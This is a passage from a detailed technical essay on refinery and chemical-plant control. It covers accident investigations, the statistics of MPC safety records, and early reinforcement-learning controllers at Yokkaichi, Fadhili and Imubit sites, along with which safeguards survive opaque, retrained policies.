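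*Accident Analysis of Industrial Automation* (2015), from the French Ministry of Ecology, Sustainable Development and Energy, comes closer to answering the question because it focuses on accidents involving automation. It covers 325 French accidents up to the end of 2012. In most of them, the automated system or the people supervising it caused the accident or made it worse. In the other 50, the problem was missing or incomplete automation.

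Refining accounts for 11 percent of these accidents but only 2.1 percent of all accidents in the national database. Refineries are highly automated, so automation is more likely to be involved when they have an accident. The difference therefore doesn't show that automation makes refineries dangerous. Nobody can calculate an accident rate from the database either, because it doesn't record hours of safe running.

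More than half of the 325 accidents happened outside normal operation. Errors by the people monitoring the plant directly caused 173, and in 70 percent of those, the operators reacted late or not at all. Hardware or software faults directly caused another 102. In over half of those, the equipment was still running but working incorrectly, which is harder to notice than a complete failure. MPC products have had the same problem with drifting sensors.

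In one of the French cases, at a chemical plant in 2005, a badly calibrated pressure sensor at a furnace outlet caused a control valve to close, and 0.6 tons of hydrogen chloride escaped in ten minutes. A second instrument was measuring the same pressure, but nothing compared the two readings. The plant later added an alarm that triggers when the readings differ.

A 2018 incident at Marathon's Detroit refinery is a closer parallel to the propane column. CSB (2025) describes it in an appendix to its report on a later fire. During a startup, much of the oil bypassed a furnace through lines that should have been closed. The temperature controller measured the temperature downstream, where the bypassed oil had rejoined the stream and cooled it. The reading was therefore too low, and the controller kept increasing the firing. The tubes overheated and filled with coke until the flow dropped so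 far that the safety system tripped the furnace. The incident caused damage but no fire.

The Detroit incident apparently involved ordinary temperature control, with no optimizer. But MPC would have responded to the false reading in much the same way, as the propane column's controller did when its sensor drifted. The incident is evidence that this kind of failure happens in real refineries, but not that MPC has caused it.

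### Accidents outside normal operation

In a catalytic cracker, the reactor is full of hydrocarbons and the regenerator is full of air, and the two must never mix. In February 2015, the cracker at ExxonMobil's refinery in Torrance, California, was in a standby mode called Safe Park while staff prepared for maintenance. Steam was supposed to hold the hydrocarbons back, but its pressure was too low, and they flowed backward into the electrostatic precipitator, a device that removes catalyst dust with electrically charged plates and produces sparks in normal use. The precipitator exploded, and debris nearly hit tanks of highly toxic hydrofluoric acid.

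According to the CSB's *ExxonMobil Torrance Refinery Electrostatic Precipitator Explosion* (2017), the refinery had never established safe operating limits for Safe Park or decided which conditions required a full shutdown, so the operators could not tell that they had gone beyond safe conditions. The refinery was also running some equipment beyond its predicted safe life.

Staff had prepared for the job by reusing a 2012 procedure that allowed exceptions to the refinery's usual safety rules, without analysing whether the conditions it assumed still held. Torrance involved no optimizer, but it is a good example of margin erosion, as are the greasing intervals at Alaska Airlines.

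Three years later, at the Husky refinery in Superior, Wisconsin, the flow was in the opposite direction. Air from the regenerator got into the hydrocarbon equipment while the refinery was shutting down its cracker for planned maintenance. Two vessels exploded, and flying metal punctured a tank of hot asphalt. The asphalt spread through the refinery and caught fire about two hours later. CSB's *FCC Unit Explosion and Asphalt Fire at Husky Superior Refinery* (2022) reports that 36 people sought medical attention and that property damage was about $550 million.

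MPC would not normally be running in either situation, because its model and its table of limits describe the plant near its usual operating point. Neither accident is therefore evidence for or against MPC. They do suggest that the most dangerous gaps in a refinery's limits are in rarely used operating modes, which an optimizer built for everyday running would not encounter. A controller that also handled startups and shutdowns would need limits that neither refinery had properly worked out.

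Some researchers think MPC could help in such conditions. Leveson and Stephanopoulos treat process safety as a control problem and name MPC among the methods that might help. *Operation Safety of Fluid Catalytic Cracking Process Via Model Predictive Control* (2019) simulates the Torrance accident, partly checks the simulation against the CSB's data, and applies a version of MPC with a built-in safety index. But the simulation's designers already knew what had gone wrong. In 2015 the refinery didn't know which pressure to watch or how low it could safely go, so it couldn't have given a controller better limits than it gave its operators.

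The best support for steadier control comes from a less famous accident, which Scott Berger and Associates' *Independent Investigation of the Catalyst Release from Martinez Refining Company* (2024) reconstructs. In November 2022, Martinez Refining Company was restarting the catalytic cracker at its refinery in Martinez, California. A valve that passes used catalyst to the regenerator normally works automatically. One morning, staff switched it to manual to deal with a brief disturbance. The disturbance ended about an hour later, but the valve stayed in manual until almost midnight.

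That evening the valve sat 37 percent open for 70 minutes while the pressure difference across it rose from 2.9 to 5.9 psi. Flow through a valve rises roughly with the square root of the pressure difference, so the catalyst flow would have increased by about 40 percent. The regenerator overfilled. About 24 tons of catalyst powder went up the stack and fell on the town, and the refinery learned of it from its neighbours the next morning.

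In automatic mode, the valve would probably have started to close as the level upstream of it fell. But the investigators also explain that people use manual control during a startup because engineers tune the automatic controls for normal conditions. This was a basic control loop, so the case supports automatic control in general more than it supports MPC.

Other recent reports have less to do with limits. CSB's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024) lists a flood of alarms and poor handling of an abnormal situation among its safety issues. CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Releases Investigation Report on Fatal Hydrogen Sulfide Release* (2026) describes how two contract workers died at the Pemex refinery in Deer Park, Texas, in 2024 after a maintenance crew opened the wrong flange and released more than 27,000 pounds of hydrogen sulfide. Missing limits are also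 a problem outside refineries. Coyle (2026) notes that CSB's report on a vessel that burst at a Givaudan plant lists safe operating limits among its five safety issues.

### Fifty minutes of alarms at Marathon's plant

Another accident in Martinez, at a former refinery Marathon had converted to renewable diesel, involved a furnace much like the one in the example. It is the most useful case for judging how much a safety margin helps, because the CSB published the temperatures.

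In November 2023, during the unit's first startup, an open valve let most of the diesel bypass the furnace. The safety instrumented system should have shut the furnace down for low flow, but its flow meter was upstream of the bypass, so it showed plenty of flow. Two of the four lit burners also had cover plates blocking their air, so unburnt fuel rose and ignited around the upper tubes.

The furnace tubes had a design temperature of 1,120 °F, or about 604 °C. At about 11:30 p.m. the upper tubes passed their alarm setting of 790 °F. By 12:20 a.m. two readings were above 1,700 °F. The staff followed the procedure and adjusted the flow, the air and the burners. They could have shut the furnace down from the control room at any time. Instead they sent an operator to turn off burners by hand, and he was standing beside the furnace when a tube burst at 12:21. He suffered third-degree burns to over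 80 percent of his body.

The hottest readings rose by an average of about 18 °F a minute. If the tubes had started 13 °C (23 °F) cooler, as the example tube was before MPC, the staff would have gained a little over a minute. At the same average rate, the alarm on the upper tubes came about 18 minutes before the design temperature.

The alarm on the lower tubes was much worse. Marathon had set it at 1,100 °F, 20 degrees below the design value, which gave about one minute's warning at that rate of temperature rise. CSB calculated that the company's own standards implied a setting of 880 °F, which would have given 13 minutes.

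The staff had known about high temperatures for 50 minutes when the tube burst, but they had no set value at which they had to stop troubleshooting. Marathon called such a value a "Not-to-Exceed limit", but its standards didn't require one for tube metal temperature. Staff told CSB that they carried on because no Not-to-Exceed alarm had sounded. A limit that required a shutdown would probably have prevented the injury, while an extra margin of a few degrees would have made little difference.

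The same open valve had caused high readings eight days earlier, during the first startup attempt. The control room asked for an infrared scan of the tubes, but a supervisor misunderstood and scanned the outside of the furnace, which was 300 to 400 °F cooler than the readings. Technical staff concluded that the thermocouples might have failed. Operators are often right to distrust a sensor, but here that distrust led staff to dismiss a real problem.

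After the fire, Marathon lowered a different Not-to-Exceed limit, the one on the temperature of the oil leaving the tubes. The CSB found that the new alarm would have sounded less than two minutes before the rupture, but the plant gives operators up to five minutes to respond to such an alarm.

### How integrity operating windows reach the controller

The American Petroleum Institute (API), which publishes many of the industry's standards, has a recommended practice for setting limits of this kind. It calls them integrity operating windows. They cover temperature, flow, sulfur content, acidity and other process conditions, and are set to prevent corrosion and other damage to equipment. They have three levels of severity.

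| Severity | What happens beyond it | Response | Example for the furnace tube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Serious damage can follow quickly | Operators take a predetermined action at once, such as shutting down | 644 °C, where the tube would last 20,000 hours |
| Standard | Damage builds up over a longer period | Operators troubleshoot and bring the value back within a set time | 619 °C, where it would last 100,000 hours |
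| Informational | Damage is slow or hard to link to one reading | An engineer follows the trend, usually without an alarm | A gradual rise in tube temperature as coke builds up |

According to CSB, API recommends these two lifetimes for furnace tubes, the shorter one for safety and the longer one for reliability. The temperatures come from applying the Larson-Miller formula to the invented tube. Its alarm at 625 °C is about 6 degrees too high to serve as a standard limit, while its MPC limit of 610 °C is below both temperatures. In these terms, Marathon's furnace had a standard limit on tube temperature but no critical one.

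Corrosion specialists usually work out the windows with process engineers and operators. Someone then has to turn each window into an alarm, an instruction or a controller limit. This is easy for tube temperature, because the control engineer can enter an MPC limit a few degrees inside the standard limit. If the controller has two sets of limits, the window belongs in the engineers' outer set.

Other windows have no obvious place in the controller. A furnace controller can't change how much sulfur is in the crude oil, and the refinery may learn the sulfur content from a laboratory sample hours later. To protect the equipment, someone has to buy or blend different crude, or lower the temperature limit while the refinery runs the high-sulfur crude.

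Windows also change as equipment ages, but the controller's limits stay the same unless someone updates them. Suppose corrosion thins the tube and lowers both temperature windows by 15 degrees, as it lowered the design value in the earlier example, so that the standard window is now 604 °C and the critical one 629 °C. If nobody changes the MPC limit, the controller will hold the tube at 608 °C, 4 degrees above its standard window, for as long as the unit runs, and the operator's screen will show no violation. Operators who habitually ran at 595 °C would have been inside the window most of the time, even without knowing it had moved.

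This is probably the most plausible way for MPC to contribute to a refinery accident, and the cushion claim is strongest here. The accident report would probably blame the failure to update the limit, which would be fair, and might never mention the controller.

Operating limits can themselves be wrong. In April 2010 a heat exchanger burst at Tesoro's refinery in Anacortes, Washington, and killed seven people. Hydrogen had seeped into the hot steel and reacted with its carbon, which weakened and cracked the metal. Refiners judged this risk from the Nelson curves, published charts of the combinations of temperature and hydrogen pressure that experience suggested were safe for each type of steel. A reconstruction by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) indicated that the steel had cracked under conditions on the safe side of its curve. The CSB's *Catastrophic Rupture of Heat Exchanger* (2014)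 lists deficient industry standards among the key issues.

If an optimizer had used that curve as a limit, nothing would have kept it well inside. Cautious operators might have stayed further away, but that would have saved the exchanger only if their margin was larger than the error in the curve, and they had no way of knowing how large the error was. Rasmussen's preference for explicit boundaries over wide margins depends on somebody knowing where the boundaries are, and at Anacortes the industry's best published estimate was wrong.

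In August 2012 a corroded pipe burst at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California. The vapour cloud ignited, and thousands of people in the surrounding area sought medical treatment. Sulfur compounds in hot oil had been corroding the steel for decades. The CSB found that the sulfur content of the crude had risen considerably over the years but stayed within the unit's design limit. The pipe wall was thinning faster than before, and the inspection programme missed how thin it had become. The accident is an example of margin being lost because the true limits move while the entered limits stay the same.

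A safe operating rate can also become unsafe quickly. The French ministry describes a refinery furnace that ran for three hours in 2005 at extremely low flow, with its low-flow protection bypassed. Coke formed inside the tubes. The next day's shift didn't know about it and raised the unit back toward its normal rate, which had been safe two days earlier. About 24 hours after the low-flow period, a tube broke and caught fire.

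### How much can a clean record prove?

In 1999, the vendors in Qin and Badgwell's survey reported about 4,500 applications of linear MPC, nearly 2,000 of them in refining. In 2003, Oil & Gas Journal put the number of advanced process control (APC) applications at 5,000. Both counts are old and probably cover somewhat different things, but thousands of these controllers have clearly existed for a long time. If none of them ever caused a serious accident, that would seem to be strong evidence that they are safe.

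If accidents happen independently at a rate r per controller-year, the chance of seeing none in N controller-years is e^(−rN). That chance falls to 5 percent when rN is about 3, so N controller-years without an accident give 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below about 3/N.

If 5,000 controllers ran for 20 years with no accidents attributed to MPC, the accident rate would be below 3 per 100,000 controller-years, or one every 33,000. This assumes that every controller was switched on and free to push toward its limits, and that investigators would attribute every accident MPC caused to MPC. Relaxing those assumptions changes the bound a great deal.

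| Assumption added | Controller-years that count | Upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | One in 33,000 |
| Controllers are on 80 percent of the time | 80,000 | One in 27,000 |
| Operators have clamped half of them | 40,000 | One in 13,000 |
| Investigators recognise MPC's role in one accident out of 100 | 400 | One in 133 |

The service factor in the second row is close to the survey averages. The figures in the last two rows are guesses, and the last one matters most. With that row included, a record of zero accidents is compatible with about 15 serious accidents a year among the 2,000 controllers that are on and free to move. If investigators never recognised MPC's role, that record would put no limit on the accident rate.

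It is hard to say how often investigators would recognize an optimizer's role in an accident. An investigator who finds a thinned pipe or a crept tube will ask about the inspections, the materials and the limits, but has less reason to ask whether an optimizer had been holding the unit 13 degrees hotter for ten years. The answer might not change the recommendation either. A sudden accident caused by a wild controller move would be much easier to spot. So the clean record is moderately good evidence that MPC rarely causes sudden disasters, but weak evidence about slow damage.

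The accident and controller counts also have to cover the same region. The CSB investigates only some accidents in the United States, while the controller counts are worldwide.

Even a good count of accidents can settle little, as the figures for furnace tubes show. CSB knows of at least eight furnace-tube ruptures from 2020 through 2024 that were serious enough that companies had to report them. Three were at chemical companies' plants and the other five were at refineries, if Marathon's converted site counts as a refinery. CSB cites an expert estimate of about 3,000 refinery furnaces in the United States, which gives a rate of roughly one serious rupture per 3,000 furnace-years.

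Suppose that exactly half of those furnaces were under MPC. If MPC made no difference, all five ruptures would fall in the MPC half by chance one time in 32. So even the most one-sided result would be only suggestive, and a doubling of the risk would be nearly impossible to detect. CSB's list of the ruptures gives dates, companies and places, but not the type of control. It does show that at least seven of the eight happened during startup, shutdown or some other abnormal operation, when MPC would often have been off.

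A comparison would also need furnaces that are alike apart from the controller, and refineries didn't install MPC at random. They tend to put it on large, profitable units, which may also have better instruments and get more attention from engineers. Those units may be safer for reasons unrelated to the controller, or more dangerous because they are bigger and run harder.

Trends over time are also hard to interpret. In the French data, the average number of automation-related accidents a year tripled between 1992–2001 and 2002–2012. The ministry thinks the spread of centralized control might explain this, since more automated plants mean more accidents that involve automation. In the United States, refiners have had a standard way to count serious releases only since 2010, when API published one. MPC had been common for years by then, so there is no consistent series from before and after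 its arrival. Refineries also added safety instrumented systems, better alarms, new inspection methods and formal safety management over the same decades, so a falling accident rate could have many causes.

CSB's newer summaries don't provide a trend either. *Incident Reports Volume 4* (2026) covers 13 releases in seven states, with two deaths, ten serious injuries and about a billion dollars of damage. But the releases date from 2020 to 2025, and one was at a steel mill.

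Near misses would be far more informative than accidents because there are so many more of them, but most reports of them stay inside the company. Marathon circulated its account of the Detroit incident among its own refineries in 2019. The details are now public because the CSB attached the account to its report on a later fire that badly burned a man.

Refineries could learn more from their own operating data. For any unit with integrity operating windows, they can count how often it goes outside them, and for how long, with MPC on and off. A simple comparison would be badly misleading, though, because operators switch the controller off when trouble starts. Suppose that in a year a unit has two excursions during 7,000 hours with MPC on and six during 1,000 hours with it off. MPC would look 21 times safer, even if all six of the others began while it was running and operators turned it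 off in response.

To correct for this, an engineer can classify each excursion by whether the controller was on an hour before the trouble began. The engineer should also check that the windows were up to date, since a tube held at 608 °C all year has no recorded excursions if nobody has lowered its limit.

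## What do reinforcement-learning controllers do in plants today?

Controllers trained by reinforcement learning have a much shorter record than MPC. *Systematic Review of Reinforcement Learning in Process Industries* (Paz Ramos and Busboom, 2025) covered research through 2024 and found that most applications still ran only in simulation. But a few of these controllers now run real equipment, including a distillation column in Japan, part of a gas plant in Saudi Arabia and dozens of refinery units.

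### Training on a simulator

An untrained policy makes more or less random moves, so developers train it on a simulator first instead of letting it learn by trial and error on a working plant. *Controller training based on historical data* (Cohen and Cohen, 2021), a patent that belongs to the refinery software company Imubit, describes a method that uses two neural networks, which are large formulas with adjustable numbers. The first is fitted to plant records, often years of them, until it can predict the next values of the controlled variables (CVs) from recent readings and moves. The second network is the policy. It makes a move from a simulated plant state, the first network predicts the result, and the policy uses that prediction to make its next move. A reward function scores the run, and the training software adjusts the policy's numbers to raise the score. The reward can include product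 prices, feed costs and how far variables go past their limits.

An MPC controller solves a new optimization problem about once a minute, with the current limits included. A trained policy calculates each move by applying its formula to the latest readings, without solving an optimization problem. In the Imubit guide *Answers to common questions about closed-loop AI control*, Buenemann compares this to a child who learns to walk by trial and error and then walks without calculating each step.

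Whether a policy stays within a limit depends on the size of the penalty in its reward. Suppose the reward for the propane column is its profit minus 20 for each unit of pressure drop over the limit, with a much larger penalty for impurity. The highest-scoring policy then runs at a feed of 7 and a heat of 5, where the pressure drop is 19, or 9 units over the limit. The excess adds 240 in profit and only 180 in penalties. At 30 per unit, the penalties would total 270, and the best policy would stay at the limit. The penalty must exceed 26.7, the limit's shadow price, to keep the policy there. Shadow prices change with the market, so if a unit of feed earned 120 instead of 100, a penalty of 30 would also be too small. An MPC controller that treats the limits as inequalities when it chooses its steady target doesn't have this problem.

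### The butadiene column at Yokkaichi

ENEOS Materials, a synthetic rubber maker, purifies butadiene for its rubber in a distillation column at its plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. Operators used to adjust two valves on the column about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible, which saves steam. The plant had tried and failed to automate the job with ordinary control loops and APC.

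Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* describes what happened next, based on a 2026 talk by Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials. Sakura spoke at a user conference held by Yokogawa, which supplied the controller and sponsored the article.

The two companies built a simulator from plant data and used it to train a policy with FKDPP, an algorithm Yokogawa had developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. FKDPP needs relatively few trials. *Smart control, real impact* (Donepudi, Wicmandy and colleagues, 2025) reports that it learned to control simulated processes such as distillation in about 30 rounds. After training, engineers checked the policy's moves and sent it back for more training if they couldn't explain its behaviour or see a clear energy saving.

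For the next six months, the policy only recommended valve settings. Operators reviewed them and typed the ones they accepted into the distributed control system (DCS), the computers that run a plant's basic control loops and operator screens.

The policy controlled the valves directly from 17 January to 21 February 2022. During those 840 hours, operators never took manual control, and all of the product met specification. At their previous pace, operators would have made more than 3,000 rounds of adjustments in that time.

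The operators were more uneasy than these figures suggest. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls that operators phoned several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI, which was using the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. The answers they got are probably part of the reason they never took over. Staff say operators are now comfortable with the controller.

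The best-known result is a 40 percent saving in steam compared with manual control. A footnote in the announcement by Yokogawa (2023) limits this figure to the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level. If that were a quarter of the column's steam, for example, the total saving would be 10 percent. Donepudi and colleagues, who work for Yokogawa and its subsidiary KBC, describe the saving as 40 percent of the column's steam, so the total saving is unclear.

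The comparison also does not show whether the policy would beat a well-tuned MPC controller. Sakura said the team looked for a job that existing methods did not do well, and did not want to replace them where they worked.

The column has run this way for more than four years. In the first year it handled changes of about 40 °C in outdoor temperature and daily changes in the feed. Sakura reported no problems with the model in that time, including through regular maintenance shutdowns.

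At ENEOS Materials, fixed rules limit what the policy can do, the DCS alarms and interlocks stay active, and operators can switch the policy off and return to conventional control. Sakura's principle was that the AI should never be the only safety barrier.

The policy's main job is to hold a level within about 5 percent of a target, and staff would like to narrow that to 2 percent. Yokkaichi is good evidence that a policy can do a difficult control job for years, but weaker evidence about optimizers that push equipment toward its limits. The economic incentive at Yokkaichi is mostly to use waste heat.

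### Gas treatment at Fadhili

Aramco's Fadhili plant in Saudi Arabia uses the same algorithm for a larger job. Its acid gas removal unit washes hydrogen sulfide and carbon dioxide out of natural gas with liquid amine, then uses steam to strip them from the amine. Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025) describes several coordinated policies that control the unit directly. Yokogawa trained them on a simulator, evaluated them, and connected them to the plant's existing control system in three phases. They seem to act through that system's basic controls, with no MPC layer in between.

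The initial results were a 10 to 15 percent cut in amine and steam use, about 5 percent less power, and much less manual intervention. The announcement gives no start date and no baseline, though the drop in manual intervention suggests that operators had been doing a lot by hand. The companies were still carrying out a detailed evaluation when they announced the results in October 2025. A later Control Global article, *AI algorithm helps optimize AGR, and save amine, steam and power*, repeats the figures.

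Extra amine gives a plant spare capacity to handle a sudden rise in hydrogen sulfide in the incoming gas. Some of the saving may have come from steadier control and some from reducing this spare capacity. Separating the two would require hydrogen sulfide readings from the treated gas before and after the change.

ENEOS Corporation, the parent group of ENEOS Materials, has a separate project at its Kawasaki refinery with the Japanese company Preferred Networks. ENEOS (2023) reports that an AI system had been running a butadiene extraction unit since January 2023, and ENEOS (2024) reports that an AI system had been running a crude distillation unit since January 2024. ENEOS's *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)* lists 24 key operating factors and 930 sensors for the crude unit. The company says both units perform better than under manual operation. "AI" here doesn't necessarily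 mean reinforcement learning, so Kawasaki may not belong with the other cases.

### Imubit's refinery controllers

Imubit has the most refinery installations of the suppliers discussed here. In *Answering the Important Questions*, Buenemann (2024) counted more than 70 live applications, over 20 of them on catalytic crackers. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Imubit launches closed-loop AI optimization solution powered by reinforcement learning* reports a total of more than 90 and a gain of 30 to 50 cents a barrel. At a refinery processing 36,000 barrels a day, that would be about 4 to 6.6 million dollars a year. The reported gain has no stated baseline, so it could be relative to manual control, MPC or a mixture of the two.

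Imubit's *AI Process Optimization* describes the preferred arrangement, in which the policy sends targets to an existing APC system, much as RTO does, and the MPC layer and its limits stay in place below it. The policy can also write directly to the DCS, usually every 2 to 10 minutes, but then there is no MPC layer to block a bad target.

In either arrangement, Imubit's on-site software blocks any setpoint outside the bounds on a manipulated variable (MV). Most of the limits that protect equipment are on controlled variables (CVs). Imubit's *Discover Your Plant's True Process Relationship* describes the policy as trained to avoid violating CV limits, but mentions the software check only for MVs.

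Operators also have fewer ways to intervene than with most MPC systems. They can drop a variable only if the policy was trained with that option; otherwise, someone has to retrain the policy. When a policy has few such options, operators are in much the same position as those at the sites Boder described that lock most of the limits.

The fullest account from a refinery, in the refining trade magazine PTQ (2025), concerns Big West Oil, which runs a 36,000-barrel-a-day plant in North Salt Lake, Utah. Big West started with the debutanizer on its catalytic cracker. The column was too small and ran near or beyond flooding almost constantly. Operators had made preventing flooding a priority, but each did it differently, and the column still flooded unpredictably.

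The policy controls the heat at the bottom of the column and a temperature at the top. PTQ reports that within a day or two the column ran much better and had room for more throughput, which eventually rose by 2 percent. As with MPC, steadier control let the plant move its target. The throughput figure doesn't show whether the column floods less often than before. Flooding frequency would be more useful for judging the column's margin.

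The comparison was probably with manual operation. Big West said in an Imubit webinar that it had evaluated APC many times but expected it to need a lot of resources and deliver limited results because the refinery had few instruments. Its operators doubted at first that the new technology would work, and worried about losing their jobs to it. The refinery chose the debutanizer partly because it had only two variables to adjust, so operators could follow what the policy was doing.

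Big West's staff also use the trained models to estimate what they would gain by pushing more flow through a valve that keeps limiting a unit. PTQ presents this as a benefit, and it can help identify equipment worth replacing. But like a shadow price, the estimate doesn't account for any lost safety margin.

Neural networks have an advantage over linear MPC models on a catalytic cracker. Making the reaction more severe produces more gasoline up to a point, after which the gasoline breaks down into gas. The gain changes sign there, so a linear model with one fixed gain must be wrong on one side of that point. Buenemann's *What the AFPM white paper says about adopting AI-based APC* shows a display that lets engineers check whether the network has learned this reversal. The display is a useful check of the simulated plant, but engineers have to run the policy through what-if cases to find out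 how it responds to the reversal.

### Do the policies keep learning?

Suppliers often make it sound as though their controllers keep learning while they run the plant. Tan (2026) writes in *AI optimisation in closed-loop control* that Imubit's technology "continuously learns". Donepudi and colleagues describe FKDPP as "constantly learning", but they also praise the Yokkaichi policy for restarting after a shutdown without retraining.

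Part of the confusion is that a policy can respond to new conditions without learning in service, which would mean changing the numbers inside it. Tan explains that Imubit's plant model takes in the last one to two hours of readings. If the feed gets heavier, those readings change, and the policy's move may change too. A frozen policy can adapt in this way as long as the new conditions resemble something in its training.

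| Controller | Does the policy change in service? | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Yokkaichi column | In separate versions | Yokogawa's customer account describes a new version in April 2022 and another in development |
| Imubit's refinery controllers | In separate versions, retrained off site | Imubit's patent and its answers to customers |
| Fadhili gas plant | Unknown | The announcement covers only training before start-up |
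| Kawasaki refinery | Unknown | ENEOS's descriptions of the system don't settle it |

Yokogawa's accounts of the controller at Yokkaichi don't quite agree. In 2023 it said that the same model could remain in use after the plant made modifications during a maintenance shutdown, but its customer account says that a more stable version started up after the shutdown. Both could be true if the old version still worked and Yokogawa replaced it anyway. Staff at the plant said they could go straight back to the current version if the next one didn't work, which suggests that the controller's parameters don't keep changing while it is in use.

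The evidence about Imubit is stronger. Its patent describes training mostly or entirely on stored data. PTQ reports that the on-site controller is fully isolated from the cloud system used for training, and Imubit tells customers that the same inputs always produce the same move. A small part of the software does update automatically, correcting its estimates of product quality as laboratory results come in, much as an MPC controller corrects its predictions.

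Imubit checks at least once a quarter whether retraining is needed, and retraining takes from several days to four weeks. After a major change to a unit, Imubit first needs two or three months of good data from the new conditions. A refinery that rebuilds part of a unit could therefore wait three or four months for a policy trained on data from the new equipment. That is no faster than updating MPC models, which Tan criticizes for taking weeks to months.

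It is less clear who approves a new version. Buenemann writes that Imubit's staff do most of the retraining and bring in the site's team to review the changes afterward, but she doesn't say whether that review must happen before the new policy starts running the unit. Forbes and colleagues wanted engineers to find out what had changed in the plant before accepting a new MPC model. If the supplier does most of the retraining, the people who know the plant best may not be the ones who investigate what changed.

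### What the successes leave out

Nearly all of this information comes from suppliers, or from customers who agreed to appear in suppliers' publicity. The Japanese government subsidized the test at Yokkaichi, according to Digital Refining's *Yokogawa and JSR use AI to autonomously control a chemical plant*. A refinery that switched off its reinforcement-learning controller after a year would be unlikely to appear in these sources. Figures showing that many MPC controllers failed within three years appeared more than three decades after Shell's first version of MPC.

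There are also too few of these controllers for a clean record to prove much. If 100 of them had each run for three years without a serious accident, the calculation used for MPC would show, with 95 percent confidence, only that the accident rate was below about one in 100 controller-years. For MPC, the most generous version of that calculation gave an upper limit of one in 33,000.

The policies also avoid the conditions in which many accidents happen. Imubit removes upsets, startups and shutdowns from its training data, and its controller switches itself off if it loses a signal it needs. This is sensible, because a policy has no basis for acting in conditions it wasn't trained on, but it means operators must take over at a difficult moment, as they do with MPC.

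The number of installations may soon grow much faster. On 19 November 2026, Yokogawa began selling a version of its CENTUM control system with AI functions as standard (*「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売*, 2026). Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), an AI-written news summary, adds that a policy trained with FKDPP can now run inside the same controller that executes the basic loops, where operators monitor it like any other loop. The product that Donepudi and colleagues describe ran on a separate station connected to the DCS. Yokogawa has installed more than 30,000 CENTUM systems since 1975, but it is not yet clear how many plants will upgrade and use the new function.

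When operators switch off MPC, the basic control loops beneath it take over, but a reinforcement-learning policy that moves the valves itself may have no such loop beneath it. Without the policy at Yokkaichi, an operator had to adjust two valves every 15 minutes, and the longer the policy runs there, the fewer operators will have done that job.

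## Which refinery safeguards still work when an opaque policy keeps retraining?

A trained policy differs from an MPC controller in two ways that matter for safety. It is opaque, meaning that engineers can't tell how it will act by reading its parameters, as they can with a table of gains, and each retraining changes those parameters. A frozen policy is also opaque, but what engineers learn by testing it remains true. RTO keeps changing its own model, but each number it changes describes something physical, such as a heat exchanger or a catalyst. A policy that is opaque and keeps retraining is harder to check than either, because engineers have to rely on tests and each new version makes the old results out of date.

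### The safeguards one by one

| Safeguard | What it relies on | With an opaque policy | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on manipulated variables | Software that blocks setpoints outside a range | Still works | Still works |
| Limits on controlled variables | A calculation that treats the limit as a constraint | Works if something outside the policy enforces the limit | The same, but engineers must retest any limit the policy only learned |
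| Constraint ranking | A preset order that the software follows | The order depends on the penalties used in training | The order can change |
| Operator-set limits | A controller that plans around the new limit | Works if training included changing limits | The policy may respond differently |
| Override | An operator who notices trouble and can run the unit | The switch works, but trouble is harder to recognize | The switch works, but experience with the old version may mislead |
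| Model review | Numbers with a physical meaning | Engineers have to test behaviour instead | Engineers have to repeat the tests |
| Independent trips | Separate sensors, logic and valves, and a correct trip value | Still works | Still works, but may have to act more often |

Limits on manipulated variables (MVs) are the easiest to enforce. A software check like Imubit's blocks any setpoint outside the allowed range, whichever version of the policy proposed it. To enforce a limit on a controlled variable (CV), software has to predict how a move will affect the plant. MPC does this, but a trained policy usually doesn't. Its training penalized violations of the limit, but the running controller may not store that limit as a number an engineer could read or change.

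Penalties also take the place of constraint ranking. Suppose the propane column's feed is stuck at 4.5 and extra butane in the feed adds 0.5 to the impurity, so the column can't meet both of its limits. Each extra unit of heat then reduces the impurity violation by one unit and increases the pressure-drop violation by one. If the reward subtracts 100 for each unit of excess impurity, 30 for each unit of excess pressure drop and 20 for each unit of heat, adding a unit of heat improves the score by 50. The best policy therefore keeps adding heat until it reaches 3, where the impurity is just within its limit and the pressure drop is 12, or 2 units over. The penalties have put product quality ahead of preventing flooding, although nobody chose that ranking. Engineers can discover this by simulating the conflict, but twenty limits make 190 pairs that might conflict, and a retrained policy may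 settle some of them differently.

An operator who caps the column's heat at 1 expects the controller to adjust everything else. MPC would cut the feed from 4 to 3. A policy trained without such caps might leave the feed at 4, which would push the impurity 1 unit over its limit. Developers can avoid this by making the operators' limits an input to the policy and varying them during training, but they have to do so for every new version. Also, if operators hold a variable still for months, the next version will have little data about its effects.

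The off switch works on any policy, as long as the plant has another way to control the process. The operator still has to recognize the trouble, which is hard when the screen can't show which limit a strange move is meant to stay within. Operators at Yokkaichi got used to their policy's unfamiliar moves by watching it for months, but some of that experience may not apply to a retrained version.

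Of the safeguards, model review loses the most value, because engineers can judge whether a 10-minute delay in an MPC model is plausible but can't judge a single neural network weight that way. In *Reinforcement Learning-based Control via Y-wise Affine Neural Networks (YANNs)*, Braniff and Tian (2025) trained a standard policy network with 67,329 parameters to adjust a single variable in one simulated reactor. Engineers can test such a network by changing one reading at a time and checking that its output moves in the right direction. They can't test every combination of readings, since 20 readings at three values each make about 3.5 billion combinations.

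Independent trips are the most reliable safeguard here, because they have their own sensors and work the same way whatever caused the problem. But retraining can change how often the plant needs them. Suppose a trip fails to act one time in 100. If the old controller pushes the unit to its trip value once in ten years, an unprotected event happens about once in 1,000 years. If a new version pushes it there once a year, an unprotected event happens about once in 100 years, even with the same trip. Trips also protect only against the conditions they measure, and many fired heaters have no trip for tube temperature.

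### Limits on average and limits at every step

Researchers have a branch of reinforcement learning for problems with limits, called constrained reinforcement learning. Its usual formulation is

maximize E[Σ γᵗ·reward] subject to E[Σ γᵗ·cost] ≤ d

where the cost records violations, d is the total allowed, and E is an average over many possible runs. The discount γ, slightly below 1, makes later periods count for less.

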